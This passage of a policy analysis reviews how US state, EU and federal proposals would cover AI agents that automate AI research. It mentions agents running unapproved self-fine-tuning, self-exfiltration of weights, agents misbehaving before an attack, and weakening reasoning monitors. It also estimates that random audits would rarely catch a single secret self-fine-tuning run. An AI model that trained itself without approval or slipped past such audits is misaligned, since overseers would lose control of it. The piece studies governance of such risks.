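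SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger, but only those responsible for critical safety risks. An engineer who maintains a computing cluster and notices a strange training job might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, after the legislature rewrote it to match California's law more closely. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the safety frameworks the two states require as identical and notes that both states use the same definition of catastrophic risk. The same unapproved runs would therefore go unreported in New York.

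The deadline is much shorter, though, at 72 hours. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) starts that period as soon as a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In the lead-up to the July attack, OpenAI staff saw agents misbehaving weeks before the company's leaders understood the problem. If such an incident were reportable, the deadline might pass before the leaders understood it.

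A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and may consider additional reporting requirements. That might allow the office to ask for figures on automated research, or a count of unapproved training runs, without a new law.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes it as a voluntary tool that helps developers show they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

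The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies to the most advanced models, requires every signatory to assess four risks, including loss of control. It lists self-improvement and "autonomously creating or improving AI models" among the possible causes of loss of control, and the ability to automate AI research as a source of risk. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework defines loss of control in almost the same words.

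Signatories may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, though each signatory sets its own criteria. Neither American law has such a rule. Signatories must also tell the EU's AI Office how they use a model to develop, oversee and evaluate other models, and how they plan to develop it further over the next six months, including with the help of AI. This would give European officials information about automated research that American regulators have no comparable right to obtain.

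Lighter checks apply throughout development, but the report to the AI Office is due only when a model goes on the European market. This timing is a weakness because a developer could use a new model for research inside the company for months before then.

The Code might require signatories to report an unapproved fine-tuning run. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including "(self-)exfiltration" of weights. The Code defines self-exfiltration and exfiltration as "access or transfer" of weights from secure storage by the model itself or by an unauthorized actor. This definition could cover an agent that copied its own weights to fine-tune them, even if the copy never left the company's cluster. Read literally, it could also cover an agent that loaded the weights because an engineer told it to. Latham & Watkins notes that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting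 serious incidents open.

The Code sets no fines, but the AI Act does. The Act set August 2, 2026, as the date when the Commission could start fining developers of general-purpose models. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, a fine of 3% would be $600 million, or 200 times New York's maximum for a repeat violation. Enforcement also takes skilled staff. The experts who led the Code's drafting recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and worried that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier.

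### The July 2026 letter

The United States has no comparable federal law. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to go further and support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They made the request in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The number of signatories later rose to 1,324, according to the blogger Willison. Fortune (2026) reported that they include Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google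 DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan.

The signatories asked for the ability to slow AI development without calling for a slowdown. OpenAI, as a company, took the same position in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It wrote that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to government-led work on tools for doing so.

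### An if-then plan from the Institute for Progress

Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, tried to turn the letter's request into policy. They note that the letter doesn't justify its claims and that "pacing" could mean almost anything. They find some empirical support for the claim that companies are approaching full automation of AI research. The claim that this would be dangerous rests more on qualitative arguments, but they consider the danger serious enough to prepare for.

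Their plan has two steps. The government would first work out which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would consider encouraging it to move computing power and researchers from those activities to safer ones. Fist and colleagues give examples of possible thresholds but do not endorse any of them:

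- **Speed:** models improve faster than a set rate on tests they have not yet saturated.
- **Cyberattacks:** an AI system finds an efficient way to break a widely used encryption system, such as RSA or AES.
- **Biology:** someone uses an AI system to design and make an effective biological weapon for less than a set sum, with equipment anyone can buy.
- **Misalignment:** a model does badly enough in a company's internal evaluations, or misaligned models cause a set amount of harm over a period of time.

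The speed threshold would have the same problem as OpenAI's fivefold threshold, which is that progress is hard to measure precisely. The biological threshold and the harm-based version of the misalignment threshold would trigger a response only after something had gone badly wrong. An agent's unapproved training run would probably not cross any of these thresholds unless it caused harm or greatly accelerated progress.

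Some of the redirected computing power would go to running existing models for customers and developing applications such as DeepMind's protein-structure system AlphaFold. The rest would go to making automated research safer, by improving the models or strengthening society's defenses against cyberattacks and pandemics. When OpenAI restricted its Astra-class models in August, researchers moved much of the freed computing power to other models, so an effective redirection would need rules about where the computing power may go.

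Safety research may also be hard to separate from the research it is supposed to replace. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that progress on alignment has been "very intertwined" with general AI progress. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback was meant to make models follow human wishes, but it was also key to training the first useful AI assistants. A company told to work on safety could therefore still end up with a more capable model.

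Fist and colleagues want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing center, to write guidelines that include thresholds and required levels of human oversight. They would give it at least $84 million a year and let it place staff inside AI companies. They do not want the government to make the guidelines binding yet.

### What governments cannot see

In an October RAND paper, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that no disclosed AI system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. This fits OpenAI's September statement, reported by Fortune (2026), that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy" its systems.

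The finding is evidence against the claim that recursive self-improvement has fully arrived, but it covers only systems that companies have disclosed. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much of their research companies have automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how many improvements came from AI's ideas. OpenAI and Anthropic have published some figures, but each company chose what to measure and when to stop.

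Sarma and colleagues also treat research agents as a present security problem, because the agents have an insider's access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who compromised one could subtly influence the systems it helps build. Their policy options are meant to work across a range of futures, since nobody knows how much AI is accelerating its own development.

### Pachocki's call for slower progress

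Pachocki, the chief scientist of an AI company, writes in an essay published on September 6 that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards, and wants governments to make international coordination a top priority.

One reason is that OpenAI's main method of oversight, monitoring a model's written reasoning, is becoming less reliable. Pachocki expects progress to depend increasingly on how much developers can trust their monitoring.

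Yet in the same essay, Pachocki writes that OpenAI is focusing its research on recursive self-improvement because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He adds that this doesn't make faster research the right choice for the field as a whole. His position is consistent if no company can slow down alone, but it also shows why a company may not slow down even when someone inside it calls for slower progress.

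### Bills in Congress

Several bills would give the government more information about automated research. None appears to have become law by early December, and any that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in January will lapse.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce regular, confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June, is more relevant to unauthorized self-improvement. According to Fist and colleagues, it would require developers to report an internal model that "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research. The word "unprompted" distinguishes what an agent does on its own from work that someone assigned to it. However, developers would have to report the ability,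 not a particular run that nobody approved.

The office of Rep. George Whitesides presents the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, from August, as a direct response to the July letter. Under the bill, CAISI could ask developers how much work their AI systems complete without human review, and it would have to test directly whether new models can do AI research on their own. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* reports that participation would remain voluntary, so a developer with something to hide could decline.

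In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department sets safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, and some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar said the bill targets recursive self-improvement.

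Representative Ro Khanna announced plans for the Human Control Over AI Act days later. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, describes the bill as a ban on self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. The ban would cover AI that can improve itself and change its objectives "without human input", according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. The bill would also place independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory and impose criminal penalties on developers who disable kill switches, logs or containment systems.

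"Human input" could be a weak test, since a one-line goal might count as input. A rule requiring approval would be clearer. A legal commentary in the National Law Review suggests that companies require documented human approval before a model modifies itself or builds its successor. It also suggests making a senior person responsible for each highly autonomous system, with the authority to pause it, much as brokerage firms name supervisors for their trading algorithms. These suggestions are advice to companies, not a bill. They resemble the rule scientists proposed in Beijing in 2024, but add a named person.

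The bans are unlikely to pass. Republicans control the current Congress, House Speaker Mike Johnson wants any safeguards to be voluntary, and Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States would "only encourage superintelligence". *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the think tank Center for American Progress, proposes that both chambers set up a joint committee on automated AI research. A committee could move faster than a new agency, but it would not by itself impose any duty on developers.

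### Statements on human control

Internationally, governments have made statements but no binding rules. On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" under which countries would agree that people must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will pursue the compact during its 2027 G20 presidency, and the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Business Quarter reported that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI law, so British developers would have no new legal duties in the meantime.

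Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. In its account of the talks, China called for keeping AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. Even a signed commitment to human control would do little to limit self-improvement unless it defined control, because a government could claim to comply while its companies' agents launched thousands of training runs that nobody had reviewed.

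### Lost benefits and foreign competition

Slower AI research could delay new medicines and economic growth. Fist and colleagues take this concern seriously, but they argue that pacing AI research could still allow much faster progress than today's. Their plan would prevent a leap as large as Anthropic's Mythos from happening every day and put more computing power into uses that benefit people now. They also warn that if governments don't prepare, a serious accident could lead to cruder measures, such as a ban on new data centers.

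Pachocki considers defense the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly, because people will need powerful, aligned AI to protect computer systems from hostile AI. The argument is strong for cybersecurity, where a better model can find and fix flaws before attackers use them, but weaker for biology, where Fist and colleagues expect fixing vulnerabilities in advance to be much harder. It also depends on the defending model being aligned, and Pachocki doubts developers can ensure that yet.

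Foreign competition is a more serious objection to an American slowdown. Fist and colleagues concede that limits enforced only in the United States could put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones. They recommend tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, more intelligence gathering on Chinese developers, and talks with China on shared guidelines. The chip controls could undermine the talks, since China may be less willing to open its data centers to a country that is trying to restrict its chip supply.

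This objection applies much less to a rule against unapproved self-improvement. A company that keeps a register of approved runs and reports violations can still do research quickly, and it has its own reasons to want control of its agents. It could lose the lead if a rule instead limited the speed of approved research.

### Checking compliance

Countries probably wouldn't agree to limits without a way to verify each other's compliance. Fist and colleagues describe several methods. Meters could record a data center's power use, which differs between training a model and running one. Special chips could certify which code they run. Inspectors could repeat a random sample of computations. A trusted AI system could also examine confidential records, report only whether they show a violation, and then erase its memory.

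None of these methods is mature, and by an optimistic count barely 50 people in the world work on them. A developer could also disguise training as ordinary use. Random checks would still deter a large secret program, as tax audits deter fraud. If inspectors repeated 1% of all jobs, and each hidden job had an independent 1% chance of selection, the chance of catching at least one of 300 hidden jobs would be

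$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{300} \approx 0.95$$

or about 95%. The chance of catching a single hidden job would be only 1%. International verification is therefore much better suited to catching a government or company that breaks an agreement on a large scale than an agent that secretly fine-tunes itself once.

Fist and colleagues think domestic rules may need no new technology, because the threat of legal action could be enough. That works if the company knows what its agents are doing, but a law that punishes false reports does little about a run the company never noticed.

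### Whether companies should shape the rules

Companies that ask for regulation may hope to influence it. Strict requirements could burden smaller companies more than leading ones, and a company can promise to slow down later without giving up anything today. Fist and colleagues try to guard against this by rejecting any new regulator that would concentrate power in a few companies.

In September, Trump said that AI companies would be "policing each other" because an accident would put their own businesses at risk. But Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives and researchers at these companies increasingly believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing,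 whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both slowed down.

Self-interest also does not explain all the support for strict rules. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, publicly backed the Sanders bill, which would halt much of their employers' most valuable work.
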